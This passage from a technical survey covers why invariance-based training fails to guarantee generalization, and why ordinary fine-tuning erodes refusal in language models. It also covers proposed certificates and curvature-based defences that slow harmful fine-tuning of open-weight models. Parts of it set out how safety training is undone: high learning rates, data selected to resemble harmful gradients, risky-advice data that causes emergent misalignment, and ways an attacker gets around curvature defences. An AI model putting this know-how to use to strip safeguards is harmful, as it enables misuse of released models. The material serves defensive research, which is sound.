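Even the guarantee for large $E$ fails when the mixture is nonlinear. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this by constructing a predictor. They draw balls around the environmental means in each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all its samples. The representation outputs only $z_c$ inside the balls, so the predictor there matches the invariant one. Outside the balls, the representation also outputs $z_e$, and the predictor matches the one from ordinary training.

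A training sample falls outside the balls with probability at most

$$p=\exp\!\big(-d_e\min(\epsilon-1,\,(\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big),$$

where $\epsilon>1$ sets their radius. The IRMv1 penalty shrinks with $p^2$. With 1,000 environmental features and $\epsilon=1.5$, $p$ is about 3 in $10^{14}$, so a dataset of a trillion examples would probably contain no sample that reveals the difference.

Suppose a new environment's mean is a little over four times as far from every training mean as a typical training sample is from its own environment's mean. With ten training environments, the bound implies that the predictor agrees with an ordinarily trained one on more than 99.9% of the new inputs. If the relation between the environmental features and the label also reverses strongly enough, and the training environments were similar to one another, the predictor gets more than 97% of the new inputs wrong.

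This existence proof shows that a low penalty and good behaviour on the training environments are not enough to establish invariance. A developer who tested this predictor on held-out data from those environments would see nothing wrong. The proof doesn't show that gradient descent would find such a predictor, and Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction needs environments that barely overlap, so that the representation can in effect memorize them.

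### The practical penalty can accept a predictor that isn't invariant

Kamath and colleagues demonstrate a further problem with IRMv1, using an example with four possible inputs. The example simplifies Colored MNIST, the benchmark that Arjovsky and colleagues introduced with IRM. In Colored MNIST, the task is to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, and each digit is red or green. Colour predicts the label in the training environments, but the correlation reverses at test time.

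In the reduced version, $X_1$ stands for the digit and $X_2$ for the colour, and each is either $+1$ or $-1$. $X_1$ disagrees with the label $Y$ with probability 0.1 in every environment. $X_2$ disagrees with $Y$ with probability $\beta$, which is 0.2 in one training environment, 0.25 in the other, and 0.9 at test time.

By symmetry, two numbers describe the relevant predictors: the prediction $a$ when both inputs are $+1$, and the prediction $b$ when $X_1=+1$ and $X_2=-1$. Flipping both inputs flips the sign of the prediction. True invariance leaves only two options, $a=b=0.8$, which ignores colour, and $a=b=0$, which predicts nothing. With squared error, a zero IRMv1 penalty requires only that the average of (prediction − $Y$) × prediction be zero in each environment. This works out as

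$$0.9a^2+0.1b^2-0.9a+0.1b\;=\;\beta\,(a-b)\,\big(0.8(a+b)-1\big).$$

The left side doesn't depend on $\beta$, so the equation can hold for two values of $\beta$ only if both sides are zero. Setting $a=b$ gives the two invariant predictors. Setting $a+b=1.25$ also works and gives $a\approx0.96$ and $b\approx0.29$, a predictor that depends heavily on colour. Since this solution satisfies the equation for every $\beta$, adding more training environments of this kind can't rule it out. The table gives half the mean squared error of each predictor.

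| Predictor | $a$, $b$ | Loss at $\beta=0.2$ | Loss at $\beta=0.25$ | Loss at $\beta=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94, 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Truly invariant | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with a very large penalty | 0.96, 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1 converges to the false solution because that solution has a lower training loss than the invariant predictor, and it then does worse at test time than ordinary training. Increasing the penalty weight $\lambda$ makes the learned predictor rely more on colour, whereas in the three-variable regression of the previous section, a larger $\lambda$ brought IRMv1 closer to the causal rule.

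Real networks showed a milder version of the problem. When Kamath and colleagues trained a small network on Colored MNIST with these noise levels, IRMv1 and ordinary training had about the same test loss. IRMv1 did clearly better on the original version, where the digit disagrees with the label 25% of the time. Sampling error also causes problems. In one example with three environments, after the noise levels were changed by at most 0.005, only the zero predictor exactly met the linear IRM condition. A finite penalty allows for such errors, but Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose its size.

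Solving the original IRM problem exactly would avoid the false solution, but IRM could still choose badly when there are several invariant predictors. Kamath and colleagues construct environments in which the average of $Y$ is always $0.3X_1$ given $X_1$ alone, and always $0.3X_2$ given $X_2$ alone. Both rules are invariant, and no invariant predictor can use both variables. The environments differ in a parameter $\theta$ between $-1/6$ and $1/3$, which controls how often $X_2$ is zero and therefore uninformative. The rule based on $X_1$ always has a loss of 0.47, while the rule based on $X_2$ has a loss of $0.47+0.09\,\theta$. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM picks the rule based on $X_2$, whose loss can approach 0.50 in other environments. The difference is small in this example, but it arises because IRM always uses training loss to choose among invariant predictors.

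The same paper also shows that a few training environments can be enough, given a strong assumption about how the unseen ones relate to them. Suppose the inputs and outputs are finite in number, and the probability of each combination is an analytic function (one given locally by a power series) of some underlying parameters. Then for almost any choice of two or more training environments, the predictors that are truly invariant across them are invariant across the whole family of environments. Continuity alone isn't enough, since a continuous family can behave one way over a quarter of its range and another way over the rest. For the weaker condition behind IRMv1, the proof requires a continuous range of training environments instead of two.

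### Fair comparisons with ordinary training

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) tested how much methods like IRM help in practice. It compared ordinary training with thirteen alternatives on seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. It hid one domain at a time, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the hidden one. The study used the same random search over 20 hyperparameter settings for every method and repeated everything three times, training 58,000 models in total.

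Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also tried three ways to choose among the 20 settings. The first uses held-out data from the training domains. The second leaves out each training domain in turn and tests on it. The third uses data from the hidden test domain, which they regard as an invalid way to benchmark but a useful reference.

| How the settings were chosen | Ordinary training, average | IRM, average | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
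|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from training domains | 66.6% | 65.4% | 51.5% | 52.0% |
| Leaving out one training domain | 63.2% | 62.0% | 36.7% | 40.3% |
| Data from the test domain | 68.7% | 66.9% | 57.8% | 67.7% |

IRM had lower average accuracy than ordinary training under all three tuning methods. It had a large advantage on Colored MNIST only when the researchers tuned it with data from the test domain, which a developer preparing for unknown fine-tuning doesn't have.

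Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz summarize their results as showing that no method beat ordinary training by more than one point. However, with one training domain left out, CORAL, a method that matches the means and covariances of features across domains, averaged 65.0%, against 63.2% for ordinary training. They report that no improvement was statistically significant and caution that negative results like theirs hold only for the settings tested. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) argues that even the benchmark's standard procedure may leak information about the test domain, and recommends testing each model on several unseen domains instead of one.

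### Networks that fit their training data perfectly

A large network can often classify every training example correctly, which researchers call *interpolation*. Once the network fits every example almost perfectly, rescaling its predictions can barely reduce the loss in any environment, so the IRMv1 penalty is close to zero whichever features the network used.

Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove a more general result, which doesn't depend on the choice of penalty. Their data have a core signal $\mu_c$ and a spurious signal $\mu_s$:

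$$x\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_c+y\,\theta\,\mu_s,\ \sigma^2 I),$$

where $\theta$ lies between $-1$ and 1 and depends on the environment. The learner gets samples from two environments and must choose a linear classifier. The *robust error* is its error at the worst possible $\theta$. For suitable signal strengths and a high enough dimension, three things hold, each with probability at least 99%:

1. A two-stage algorithm learns a classifier with a robust error below any target chosen in advance.
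2. Some simple classifier fits all the training data with a positive margin, meaning that every example lies on the correct side of the boundary with some room to spare.
3. Any learned classifier that fits all the training data with at least a given margin has a robust error of at least one half, no better than guessing. That margin can be as small as one likes, as long as it is positive.

The proof treats the classifier as a weighted sum of the training examples. In very high dimensions, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly orthogonal, so fitting each example with a margin requires putting some weight on it. Examples from the environment with $\theta=1$ contain the spurious signal $\mu_s$, and the weights on them add it to the classifier. In this setting, there is a perfectly fitting classifier that ignores $\mu_s$, but no algorithm can reliably identify it from the training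 data.

In simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other, IRMv1 and four other methods did better than ordinary training in low dimensions. As the dimension grew, all five fitted the training data perfectly and lost their advantage, and IRMv1 became almost indistinguishable from ordinary training.

This matters for language models because they have billions of weights, while a safety-training set may have only thousands of examples. After a few passes through such a set, the model can fit it almost perfectly, and an invariance penalty computed on the same examples may then have little effect. The theorem covers only linear classifiers, though Wald and colleagues expect it to extend to nonlinear ones. It also doesn't apply to a model that is far from fitting its data, as is usual when a model is trained on each text in a huge corpus about once.

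Their two-stage algorithm avoids the problem by splitting the data. It first fits a separate classifier to each environment using half the examples, then uses the other half to find a combination of the two classifiers that meets an invariance condition. The second stage can't fit every example because it adjusts only two numbers. A variant also worked on photographs of birds, where the goal was similar error rates on land and water backgrounds. The penalty reduced the gap in error rates by 20% on average at every network size tested, while in the usual one-stage training the penalty stopped working once the model fitted the data perfectly. For a language model, a similar precaution would be to compute the invariance penalty on examples the model hasn't trained on and adjust only a few weights in response.

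### Proposed repairs

Several later methods address particular failures by adding an assumption or changing the objective. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) studies classification problems in which the invariant features already contain all the information about the label. It proves that generalization in these problems requires stronger limits on how environments may differ than regression does, and that invariance alone is insufficient even with those limits. The paper therefore adds an *information bottleneck*, which limits how much information the representation may carry. If colour adds nothing about the label once the shape is known, representations with and without colour can both meet the IRM condition, and the bottleneck favours the one without it.

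*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that repeatedly matches feature distributions across environments. In a variant of Rosenfeld's model, the algorithm needs a number of environments proportional only to the logarithm of the dimension of the environmental features, while IRM and ordinary training still need a number proportional to the dimension itself.

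*Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) drops the IRM objective and looks for the directions in which environments differ. One version, ISR-Mean, compares the average features of a class across environments and discards the directions in which the average moves. In the worked example with two environmental features, the averages (2, 1) and (1, 2) differ only in the direction (1, −1), so the method would keep the sum of the two features, which misled IRM. Wang and Balasubramaniam (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, prove that ISR-Mean succeeds with $d_e+1$ environments, the same threshold as for IRM. With $k$ classes whose averages move in different ways, the number falls to roughly $d_e/k+1$.

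A second version, ISR-Cov, compares covariances and needs only a fixed number of environments, however large $d_e$ is. This works if the noise in the environmental features varies between environments, because the change in noise then reveals all of those features at once. In the worked example the noise is the same in both environments, so ISR-Cov would find no features to discard. Both versions can run on the features of an existing model, and they improved worst-case accuracy on three real image and text datasets.

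In *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) argue that IRM's poor results are partly due to how researchers trained and tested it. Researchers had usually trained on all 50,000 Colored MNIST images at each step. Using about 1,000 per step raised IRMv1's average accuracy from 67.1% to 68.3%, compared with 49.2% for ordinary training and a theoretical maximum of 75%. Zhang and colleagues also tested each model in 19 environments instead of the usual one. IRMv1 came last of three variants in the usual environment but had the best average across all 19.

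Zhang and colleagues' own variant, BLOC-IRM, trains one classifier per environment on a shared representation, averages the classifiers, and adjusts the representation until the average is nearly optimal in each environment. In the setting where Kamath and colleagues had shown IRMv1 failing, BLOC-IRM reached 84.2% accuracy, compared with 83.1% for ordinary training and 76.9% for IRMv1. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this advantage over ordinary training is not large. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, BLOC-IRM reached 70.3%, ordinary training 70.0% and IRMv1 68.9%. Nearly all the variants they tested, including BLOC-IRM, also lost accuracy on Colored MNIST when they made the network wider than the usual 390 units, which suggests that these methods may work poorly in much larger models.

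The newest theorems still depend on assumptions about the environments. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves that in a linear model, among predictors whose risk is equal in every environment, the one with the lowest risk has exactly the causal coefficients. The proof requires environments diverse enough to leave only one solution. It also requires noise of constant variance, which the three-variable regression lacks. *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions* (2026) uses an invariance penalty to train models that generate outcomes under hypothetical interventions. It bounds how far the result falls short of the best invariant model in the chosen class, including any shortfall caused by enforcing stability across environments. One assumption is that the penalty properly approximates invariance, which was false in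 Kamath's four-input example.

### An illustrative count for fine-tuning

Suppose, for illustration, that the linear model of Rosenfeld and colleagues applies and that future fine-tuning tasks can differ in 300 independent ways, each changing how some feature of a prompt relates to the safe response. IRM would then need at least 301 suitably varied training tasks to rule out task-dependent features. With three tasks, a representation that met the IRM condition could still use 298 dimensions of these features, and with thirty tasks it could use 271.

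Wang and colleagues added an invariance penalty to unlearning and found that one fine-tuning dataset worked as well as three. When one dataset is the only environment, any solution ordinary training would choose already satisfies the IRM condition, so the benefit they measured probably has some other cause.

The better algorithms might lower this count. The logarithm of 300 is about 5.7, so iterative feature matching might need only a few dozen tasks, depending on the unspecified constant in the logarithmic bound. A method based on covariances might need two or three. Both estimates assume that fine-tuning tasks vary as the corresponding theorem requires, and they apply to a classifier whose weights stay fixed after training. The figure of 300 is invented, and the real number could be much smaller or larger.

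## Why ordinary fine-tuning moves a model away from safe behaviour

Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the data contain nothing harmful, and the invariance theorems explain little about why this happens or how fine-tuning changes the weights. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models for one pass on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, then sent them 330 harmful requests. The share of answers with the worst harm rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat, which was trained at the officially recommended settings.

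Newer models show the same weakness. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that five passes of full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. LoRA fine-tuning on 100 examples did not raise the rates, which were 2.4% and 4.5% afterwards, but with 5,000 examples the rate for Llama reached 44.8%.

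Some of this damage may come from training too aggressively. In the full fine-tuning runs, Llama's score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, which is close to random guessing. Few users would keep such a model. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) argues that poor training settings often cause the safety loss, and that no inherent trade-off makes it unavoidable. Better choices of learning rate, batch size and number of steps cut unsafe responses from 16% to about 5%.

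However, users may have a reason to choose settings that are worse for safety, because these can improve accuracy on the task. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on seven ordinary tasks. Raising the learning rate tenfold, from 0.00002 to 0.0002, made the safety loss much larger on most tasks but usually improved task accuracy. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found that seemingly trivial changes to the set-up shifted safety scores by surprising amounts, so small differences between individual runs deserve little weight.

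In a related effect, *emergent misalignment*, training on bad examples from one narrow subject causes bad behaviour well outside it. In one experiment described below, training on 100 examples of risky financial advice made a model comply with harmful requests almost as readily as training on openly harmful examples did. Such data may pass a filter for toxic content, but they do not count as benign here because the advice is deliberately bad.

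### Why random updates would do little harm

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, begin with an argument that benign fine-tuning should be safe. They describe a safety behaviour by a set of prompts with ideal responses. The safety loss $L$ is the average drop in the log-probability of those responses compared with the released model. If the released weights $\theta^*$ already reproduce the ideal responses exactly, $L$ is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero. For a small weight change $\Delta$, the damage is then approximately

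$$L(\theta^*+\Delta)\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}F\,\Delta.$$

The *Fisher information matrix* $F$ measures how strongly each direction of weight change affects the response probabilities. Its eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are the sensitive directions, in which a small weight change alters those probabilities a lot.

If fine-tuning moved a model's $n$ weights a distance $\eta$ in a random direction, the expected damage would be $\eta^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(F)/(2n)$. If a model with eight billion weights had 100 sensitive directions, only about one part in 80 million of a random update's squared length would lie along them, and refusal would hardly change.

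The measurements above contradict this prediction, so at least one of its assumptions is wrong. Springer and colleagues reject two of them. Fine-tuning updates follow the gradient of a particular task, so they aren't random, and the geometry changes as the weights move.

### The Alignment Instability Condition

Let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at $\theta^*$ and $H$ the matrix of its second derivatives there. Let $P$ be the projection onto the $d$ most sensitive directions. The *Alignment Instability Condition* has three parts:

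1. *Low-rank sensitivity.* The $d$ largest eigenvalues of $F$ are all at least $\lambda$, and the remaining ones add up to at most a small number $\varepsilon$.
2. *Initial orthogonality.* At the start, the fine-tuning gradient has almost no component in the sensitive directions: $\|Pg\|\le\varepsilon$.
3. *Curvature coupling.* As training proceeds, its path bends towards the sensitive directions: $\|F^{1/2}PHg\|\ge\gamma$.

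The factor $F^{1/2}$ weights each direction by the square root of its sensitivity. The vector $Hg$ appears because Springer and colleagues treat training as continuous movement down the gradient. The weights start with velocity $-g$, and differentiating once more gives an acceleration of $Hg$. For a short training time $t$,

$$\theta(t)-\theta^*=-t\,g+\tfrac{t^2}{2}Hg+O(t^3).$$

Multiplying by $F^{1/2}P$ leaves only the movement that matters for safety. The second part of the condition keeps the first term small, while the third part puts a floor under the second term. This gives the drift bound

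$$\|F^{1/2}P(\theta(t)-\theta^*)\|\ \ge\ \tfrac{\gamma}{2}t^2-\varepsilon t-O(t^3).$$

The proof also multiplies the $\varepsilon t$ term by the square root of the largest eigenvalue of $F$. Without that factor, the bound is positive only after $t=2\varepsilon/\gamma$. The damage is about half the square of the quantity on the left, so once the $t^2$ term dominates, early damage grows roughly as $\gamma^2t^4/8$, and doubling the training time multiplies it by about 16.

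In plain gradient descent, $t$ is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps. When the initial gradient is orthogonal to the sensitive directions, early damage grows as $t^4$, so a tenfold higher learning rate would multiply it by 10,000 over the same number of steps, as long as the approximation holds. Initial orthogonality still helps, because a gradient that already points into those directions causes damage proportional to $t^2$, which is larger than $t^4$ at short times.

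### Checking the fourth-power law

An example with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how the drift arises. Both start at zero, the fine-tuning loss is $-a-ab$, and the safety loss is $50b^2$. At first only $a$ moves, which doesn't change the safety loss. But once $a$ is positive, increasing $b$ also lowers the fine-tuning loss, so $b$ grows as about $t^2/2$, where $t$ is training time. The safety loss is 0.00125 at $t=0.1$ and 0.0201 at $t=0.2$, about 16 times as large.

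Here $\lambda=100$ and $\gamma=10$, and the formula $\gamma^2t^4/8$ gives the correct value of 0.00125 at $t=0.1$. Springer and colleagues state the law as proportional to $\lambda\gamma^2t^4$, which counts sensitivity twice, because their formal definition of $\gamma$ already includes it through $F^{1/2}$. Their proof ends with $\gamma^2t^4$. The extra $\lambda$ belongs only in the informal version in their introduction, where the drift and its coupling are not weighted by $F^{1/2}$. The double counting doesn't change the fourth power, but it does affect comparisons between models. If sensitivity rose tenfold and nothing else changed, the damage would rise tenfold, but the stated formula with the formal $\gamma$ gives a hundredfold rise.

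A more serious problem is that the proof subtracts an error term that can be as large as a multiple of $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ at short times. Changing the safety loss in the example to $50(b-a^2/2)^2$ leaves its second derivatives at the start the same, so all three parts of the condition still hold with the same constants. But the low-loss region is now a curved valley, and training happens to follow it closely. At $t=0.1$ the damage is about 160,000 times smaller than before, and it grows with the eighth power of time.

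This example shows that the three-part condition alone does not guarantee the fourth-power law. An appendix to the paper rules the example out by also requiring the coupling to be stronger than the rotation of the sensitive directions during training. The example is artificial and gives no reason to think that real networks follow such valleys.

Even with the extra requirement, the result covers only an early period of unspecified length, and it assumes smooth gradient flow, while real optimizers take discrete, noisy steps. Springer and colleagues call the degradation structurally inevitable, but this applies only to tasks that satisfy the condition, and they never measure $\gamma$ for a language model because doing so takes too much compute. They also don't plot damage against training time to check for fourth-power growth.

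The theorem still implies a weakness in defences that choose a set of safe directions once and never update it, and in invariance penalties on gradients at the released weights. Even if such a defence removed all overlap between the fine-tuning gradient and the sensitive directions at those weights, the $t^2$ drift would remain.

### Tests on two small models

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets. Another model rated the answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. The "selected" Alpaca examples in the table are ones that earlier researchers picked because their gradients resemble those of harmful data.

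| Fine-tuning data | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.77 | 1.10 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 1.76 | 1.31 | 2.92 | 2.68 |
| School mathematics, 100 examples | 1.38 | 1.10 | 3.42 | 3.63 |
| Alpaca, 100 selected examples | 3.70 | 1.18 | 3.68 | 3.15 |
| Financial advice that is risky | 3.82 | 4.71 | 3.78 | 3.94 |
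| Medical advice that is bad | 3.65 | 2.46 | 3.86 | 3.92 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.51 | 4.89 | 3.98 | 4.55 |

The paper reports that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but Llama scored no worse than the original model after LoRA training on mathematics or summaries. Its Llama and Qwen results aren't directly comparable because Qwen's learning rate was twice Llama's. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses in Gemma-2-2B and the larger Llama-3.1-8B after LoRA training on the same mathematics dataset, so the first paper's Llama result does not show that LoRA training on mathematics is safe in general.

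Springer and colleagues tested the geometry by computing an *overlap score*, $\Delta^{\top}F\Delta$, from a compressed version of each weight change. The score is twice the damage predicted by the quadratic formula. Under full fine-tuning, it separated the bad-advice and openly harmful datasets from the benign ones, but did not pick out the selected Alpaca examples.

Under LoRA, the fine-tuning method most people use, the score showed no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weights, which would make an $F$ measured beforehand less reliable, or that the damage depends on curvature that the score omits. They also present the score as a way to assess risk in advance, but calculating it requires the finished weight change, and by then a user could test the model's refusals directly.

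The evidence for low-rank sensitivity is also limited. The eigenvalues of $F$ fell off steeply, but the estimate used only 100 safe responses. If each response contributes one gradient, the estimated matrix can't have more than 100 nonzero eigenvalues, whatever the true matrix looks like. Guo and colleagues made a better comparison by estimating $F$ from 100 refusals and from 100 science answers. The most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science. Some of that difference may be because refusals tend to use similar words.

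### A pull back towards pretraining

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) offers an explanation based on the quantity of data. The paper uses compression to measure how closely a model fits each dataset it has learned from, because a model that predicts a dataset well can also compress it well. Its theorem considers a large pretraining set, a small alignment set and an even smaller new set. As the new set grows, the fit to the alignment data worsens faster than the fit to the pretraining data, roughly in proportion to how much larger the pretraining set is than the alignment set. If it is 10,000 times as large, the alignment fit worsens about 10,000 times as fast. The paper calls this *elasticity*, by analogy with stiff and soft springs connected in series.

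The theorem assumes a model trained on all three datasets together, with probabilities that follow a particular distribution. Real fine-tuning minimizes the loss on the new data alone, with no pretraining text, so the theorem doesn't explain why the model would move back towards its pretrained behaviour.

The experiments test two consequences. To test *resistance*, Ji and colleagues saved models at successive stages of fine-tuning and trained each to imitate another. Training a later model to imitate an earlier one gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, although some differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721).

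To test for *rebound*, researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safety training started out safer but lost their safety faster before the decline levelled off. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. The unsafe examples directly opposed the earlier training, so these tests don't show that training on mathematics problems would have the same effect. It is also hard to tell from them whether the models were returning to pretraining behaviour or simply learning the unsafe examples.

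### Refusal as a route to the output

Guo and colleagues propose that safety training mostly teaches the last layers to turn internal signals of harm into a refusal. Benign fine-tuning disrupts this conversion but leaves most of the signals intact. When the researchers decoded the intermediate layers of a fine-tuned model, the score for refusal words still rose in layers closer to the output, but the score for compliant words rose higher.

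The recovery experiments are the best evidence for this account. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0%, and relearning from scratch would probably take more than ten. After 5,000 benign examples, fifty safety examples were enough. In a Llama model with extensive safety training, starting each response with a fixed apology cut unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% with no further training. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) similarly found that fine-tuning suppressed refusals in audio models but preserved their detection of harm.

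Guo and colleagues copied the final layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one and recovered 96.9% of the difference between refusal and compliance. This is weaker evidence about where the damage began than it looks. The model does almost no computation after the final layer, so copying that layer's activations should reproduce the safe model's next word wherever the damage began.

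They also found that safety training reduced the largest eigenvalues of $F$ by a factor of roughly 100 in most layers, and that benign fine-tuning then raised the last layer's largest eigenvalue 11.2-fold. They estimated $F$ from gradients on fixed refusals, and these gradients shrink towards zero when the model already refuses with near certainty. The eigenvalues may therefore have fallen because the model learned to refuse and risen because it stopped refusing, which would make the rise a symptom of the damage. Invariance penalties have the same problem when a network fits its training data perfectly.

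### Where the explanations disagree

Elasticity and the fourth-power law predict different time courses. Ji and colleagues found that safety declined quickly at first and then more slowly, while the law of Springer and colleagues implies that the decline starts slowly and then accelerates. Most published measurements start too late to decide between them. For example, Guo and colleagues' runs on 100 examples took 25 steps, and most of the damage was done by then. A better test would measure the probability of refusal after every early step, at several learning rates. The percentage of unsafe answers is a poor substitute because it can jump even when the underlying probabilities change smoothly.

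The accounts also differ on whether more safety training helps. Rebound implies that a model with more safety training should lose its safety faster. Guo and colleagues trained models on either 256 or about 10,000 extra safety examples, which reduced unsafe answers to 0%, and then fine-tuned them on 100 benign examples. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers after the benign fine-tuning.

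| Model and benign data | No extra safety training | 256 examples | About 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 75.4 | 85.7 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 66.9 | 71.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 63.6 | 72.4 | 67.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Dolly | 73.6 | 79.6 | 67.8 |

In all four rows, a little extra safety training left the model less safe after fine-tuning than no extra training, which fits rebound. But a lot of extra training gave better results than a little, and rebound doesn't explain that. Both patterns could be real, since Ji and colleagues used opposing data and Guo and colleagues used benign data.

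Recovery distinguishes the explanations more clearly. If models resist alignment, restoring refusal should be harder than losing it, but ten safety examples undid the effect of 100 benign ones, as the routing account predicts. The fourth-power law doesn't cover recovery, so it could be true alongside the routing account. Curvature would then determine how the weights drift, and routing would determine which behaviour breaks first.

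None of these accounts requires a separate region of the weights for safety, and *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found no evidence of one. The main directions of weight change under helpful and harmful training overlapped strongly, which suggests that both learn along a shared set of directions. This is relevant to the earlier idea of using a few practice fine-tuning runs to bound the damage from future ones. That bound used the gradient of the safety loss, which is zero in the quadratic approximation. But the same assumption about future weight changes, with a size factor of $c$, also limits the quadratic damage to $c$ times its average in the practice runs.

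Shared directions make that assumption more plausible. They also make the damage in the practice runs harder to reduce, because the developer has to make refusal insensitive to changes along the same directions the model needs to learn users' tasks.

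## What can be proved about slowing harmful fine-tuning

Some researchers accept that harmful fine-tuning will eventually bring the unwanted behaviour back, and try to prove that this takes a long time.

### What a certificate has to bound

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues gave a formal definition of a certificate, the proved lower bound on recovery time. The developer computes a statistic $\gamma(\theta)$ from the released weights $\theta$, such as a measure of curvature or of how much the model still knows. A function $B$ turns the statistic into a number of steps, and the certificate is the inequality

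$$B(\gamma(\theta))\ \le\ \inf_{\mathcal A\in\mathfrak A}\ \tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;\mathcal A).$$

Here $\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;\mathcal A)$ is the recovery time under procedure $\mathcal A$ when the target loss is $\epsilon$, and the infimum is the recovery time of the fastest procedure in the family $\mathfrak A$. The inequality has to hold for every model and attack dataset in the stated class, so measuring recovery times on a few models can't establish it. If $\mathfrak A$ contains a single procedure, the certificate is only *attack-relative*. A bound of one step is trivial, since the loss starts above $\epsilon$ and any attack needs at least one step.

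This definition counts only training steps. An attacker may first change the weights in a way that leaves the outputs alone, and that work adds nothing to the count. The count also ignores what each step costs. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, measure resistance in GPU-hours instead. For an original model $f$ and its defended version $g$, they require

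$$C_{\mathcal T}(g\to p)\ \ge\ \kappa\, C_{\mathcal T}(f\to p),\qquad \kappa>1,$$

for any task $\mathcal T$ and performance level $p$. The cost $C$ is that of the cheapest strategy that reaches $p$, including any trial runs the attacker needs to find good settings. The defence has to work against someone who knows exactly how the developer built it, though not any secret numbers used along the way.

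No defence can make $\kappa$ arbitrarily large, because an attacker can always train a comparable model from scratch or *distil* one (train a new model to imitate the defended model's outputs). If fine-tuning the original takes 100 GPU-hours and distillation takes 100,000, then $\kappa$ can't be much more than 1,000. The inequality covers any task, so a defence that satisfies it also increases the compute needed for harmless fine-tuning.

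### Slowing training with curvature

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, considered three ways to slow gradient descent. A developer could release weights from which the attacker's training gets stuck at a high loss, but such weights seem to be rare in deep networks, and finding them is computationally intractable. The developer could also move the weights far from any that perform the harmful task, but pretrained weights are already close to good solutions for most tasks, and earlier attempts to increase the distance failed. The remaining option was to change the curvature, which is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move.

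For the loss $\tfrac12(Lu^2+v^2)$, where $u$ and $v$ are two weights, one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $u$ by $1-\eta L$ and $v$ by $1-\eta$. If $\eta$ exceeds $2/L$, $u$ grows in magnitude at every step and training diverges. When $L=1$, a learning rate of 1 reaches the minimum in one step. When $L$ is a million, the rate has to stay below 0.000002, and at 0.000001 it takes about 2.3 million steps to shrink $v$ to a tenth of its starting value.

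Rounding further limits the attacker. Many language models fail to learn when the learning rate is below about $10^{-6}$, because the updates are so small that rounding removes them. If the curvature is high enough, every learning rate is either too large for stable training or too small to change the model. The lower limit on the learning rate is an observation about current training set-ups, not part of a theorem.

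To raise curvature in a real network, the developer needs to know what determines it. In a chain of three weights with output $\theta_3\theta_2\theta_1x$, the second derivative with respect to $\theta_1$ and $\theta_3$ is $\theta_2x$, so a larger middle weight means more curvature. Rosati and colleagues prove a version of this for weight matrices. The largest curvature is at least the largest singular value of one matrix (the most it can stretch a vector) multiplied by factors that depend on the neighbouring layers. Two of these factors measure how well the layers' main directions line up. The bound is weak when those directions line up badly, so changing several layers is safer than changing one.

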